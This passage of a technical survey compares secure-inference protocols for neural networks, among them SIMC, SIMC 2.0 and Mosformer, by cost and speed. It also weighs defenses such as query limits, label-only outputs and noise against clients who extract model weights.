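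Almost 99% of Muse's communication comes from the non-linear layers, so SIMC concentrates on them. With 128-bit labels and a 44-bit prime, Xu and colleagues' formulas give about 186 kilobytes per ReLU for Muse and 4.2 for SIMC, excluding the circuit's gates. With its gates included, SIMC needs about 12 kilobytes. For common activation functions, SIMC needs 28 to 33 times less communication than Muse and performs at least four times better.

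The gain from SIMC to SIMC 2.0 is smaller. According to the abstract, the garbled circuit shrinks by about two thirds, but the number of AND gates, which account for most of a circuit's size, falls by only about a third, from 249 to 161. Communication per ReLU falls by 23%, from 11.92 to 9.21 kilobytes. The table gives results for complete neural networks run over a local network. The first is a small one for handwritten digits, and the others classify CIFAR-10 images.

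| Network | Time, SIMC | Time, SIMC 2.0 | Data sent, SIMC | Data sent, SIMC 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-128-10 | 0.14 s | 0.11 s | under 0.01 GB | under 0.01 GB |
| AlexNet | 81.0 s | 35.2 s | 0.42 GB | 0.29 GB |
| ResNet-18 | 77.1 s | 35.0 s | 4.27 GB | 3.04 GB |
| ResNet-50 | 434.8 s | 111.3 s | 29.50 GB | 21.00 GB |
| ResNet-101 | 802.3 s | 186.5 s | 46.13 GB | 31.85 GB |

Total data for the four larger networks falls by 29 to 31%, which is more than the 23% saved on each ReLU. Xu and colleagues say that communication in the linear layers stays the same, so at least one of these figures must be slightly off.

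Much of SIMC 2.0's speedup comes from performing far fewer rotations of encrypted vectors, 25 times fewer for ResNet-18. This is unrelated to checking the client, and a similar change could make a semi-honest protocol faster too. The ratios between Muse, SIMC and SIMC 2.0 can't be multiplied to get the overhead over Delphi, because they come from different networks and measure different things. An operator would need a direct comparison on its own network.

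### Three-party protocols and transformers

Muse supports convolutional networks with ReLU, and Xu and colleagues tested SIMC 2.0 on image networks. According to *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025), most protocols for transformers still assume semi-honest parties, mainly because of the overhead of securing the complicated non-linear functions against malicious parties. A protocol that tags values must keep those tags valid through softmax or GELU, as it does through ReLU.

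Cheng and colleagues' own protocol is secure against malicious parties and runs the early language models BERT and GPT-2. On a single transformer block, it was up to 5.3 times faster than earlier maliciously secure protocols and needed up to 4.3 times less communication. They also report that its online performance matches or exceeds that of leading semi-honest systems. But it requires three computing parties, so a company that wants to use it in place of Delphi has to find a third party whose role both the company and its clients accept.

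*Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) also adds a party, a semi-honest helper that must not collude with the others. The service provider can be the helper only if it holds no input data, so it can't fill that role in the usual Delphi arrangement, where it owns the weights. The paper criticises protocols that only abort when they detect cheating, because a cheater might get the output first and keep it from the honest parties. This matters less in Delphi's setting, since the server isn't supposed to receive an output.

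A third party can also create a new way to steal the model. *SONNI* (2025) considers a system in which a separate server computes on data encrypted under several keys. A server that deviates even slightly can leak the model's parameters undetected. The paper proposes a protocol that withstands a dishonest server together with a dishonest client or model provider.

The two-party transformer protocols of 2026 would need tags in several new places. In Zhu and colleagues' system, every intermediate value is either a ciphertext under the client's key or a pair of additive shares, and the client decrypts whenever a value changes from one form to the other. The tags would have to stay valid through each conversion. The system also uses CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic, but the tags described above must match exactly.

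In SecMoE, by Shen and colleagues, the two parties also hold shares of a hidden vector that selects which expert sub-networks process the input. If the client could shift its share, it could mix in an expert that the network had not selected, so the vector would need a tag too. Yang and colleagues prove that their linear-layer algorithms can be combined with secure later steps that use the resulting shares. Their proof assumes semi-honest parties, so it does not cover a client that changes a share between steps.

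### Query limits, labels and noise

If the overhead of authenticated shares is too high, an operator could try to make the attack on Delphi harder, most simply by limiting queries. The client needs about 125,000 queries to recover the CIFAR-10 network with 1.2 million weights, so a limit of 1,000 queries per account would force it to use about 125 accounts. But Srinivasan and colleagues point out that clients can easily remain anonymous. If only the last layer is secret, as in the retrained public network, 257 queries are enough, so the client needs only one account.

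Strict limits also affect honest customers. A home camera that submits one picture a minute makes 125,000 queries in 87 days.

Returning only a label removes the linear equations, but the tie test in *SEEK* still recovers the weights. It needs up to 50 queries per parameter on average, compared with one query for every ten parameters when the client sees ten scores. For the same CIFAR-10 network, the total would rise from 125,000 to as many as 62 million queries. This is a substantial obstacle, but customers lose the scores they could use to judge how confident the network is.

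RobPI, by Xue and colleagues, adds random noise to the scores so that an attacker often misjudges whether a change to the image has lowered the score. They tested it against their own attack, which manipulates predictions with altered images and never alters a share. At the noise level they used, a standard deviation of 0.1, their formula gives a 36% chance that the noise reverses a true score difference of 0.05 and an 8% chance that it reverses one of 0.2.

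On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded about 94% of the time without a defense. With the noise and a network trained to tolerate it, 91.88% of attacks meant to produce a particular wrong class failed, as did 63.36% of those where any wrong class counted as success. The network classified 74.55% of unaltered images correctly.

These results depend on a limited number of queries. When the attacker sent each image three times and averaged the scores, the failure rate for targeted attacks fell from 91.88% to 83.52%. With five copies it rose to 91.98%, because the attacker had only about 300 queries in total and could try far fewer changes. An attacker with no query limit could send more copies of each image without having to try fewer changes.

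Noise is less effective against altered shares, because the client can choose how strongly a weight affects the score. Suppose the weights are multiples of 0.125 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the client overwrites an activation with 1, the score equals the weight plus the noise, and rounding to the nearest multiple gives the wrong weight about half the time. If the client instead uses 10 and divides the score by 10, the standard deviation of the error falls to 0.01, and rounding practically always gives the right weight.

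Noise has a larger effect when the weights are more precise. If they are multiples of 1/1,024, the client would have to repeat each query about 6,700 times, even with an activation of 10, to recover all but about one weight in 16,000 exactly. An approximate copy, however, may tolerate errors of 0.01, and the client can get that close without repeating queries. RobPI's experiments don't test this case, so the 91.88% doesn't measure how well noise protects the weights.

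### Extraction through permitted inputs

Even if the protocol catches every altered message, the server still has to answer ordinary queries, so black-box extraction remains possible. The attack that Xue and colleagues carried out with altered images also remains possible. It took about 200 queries on average to cause a targeted misclassification on CIFAR-10.

A faster protocol also makes black-box extraction faster. The attack on a 784-64-64-10 network for handwritten digits took 8.4 to 13.6 million queries. SIMC 2.0 evaluates a slightly larger network in 0.11 seconds, so the queries would take 11 to 17 days at that rate. Fixed-point rounding would probably make the attack harder.

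The repair makes query limits more useful. For the 784-32-1 network, a client that alters its shares needs about 25,000 queries, while the 2020 black-box attack needed about 602,000. At one query a minute, the first attack takes 17 days and the second takes 418. With ten accounts, the black-box attacker could still finish in 42 days.
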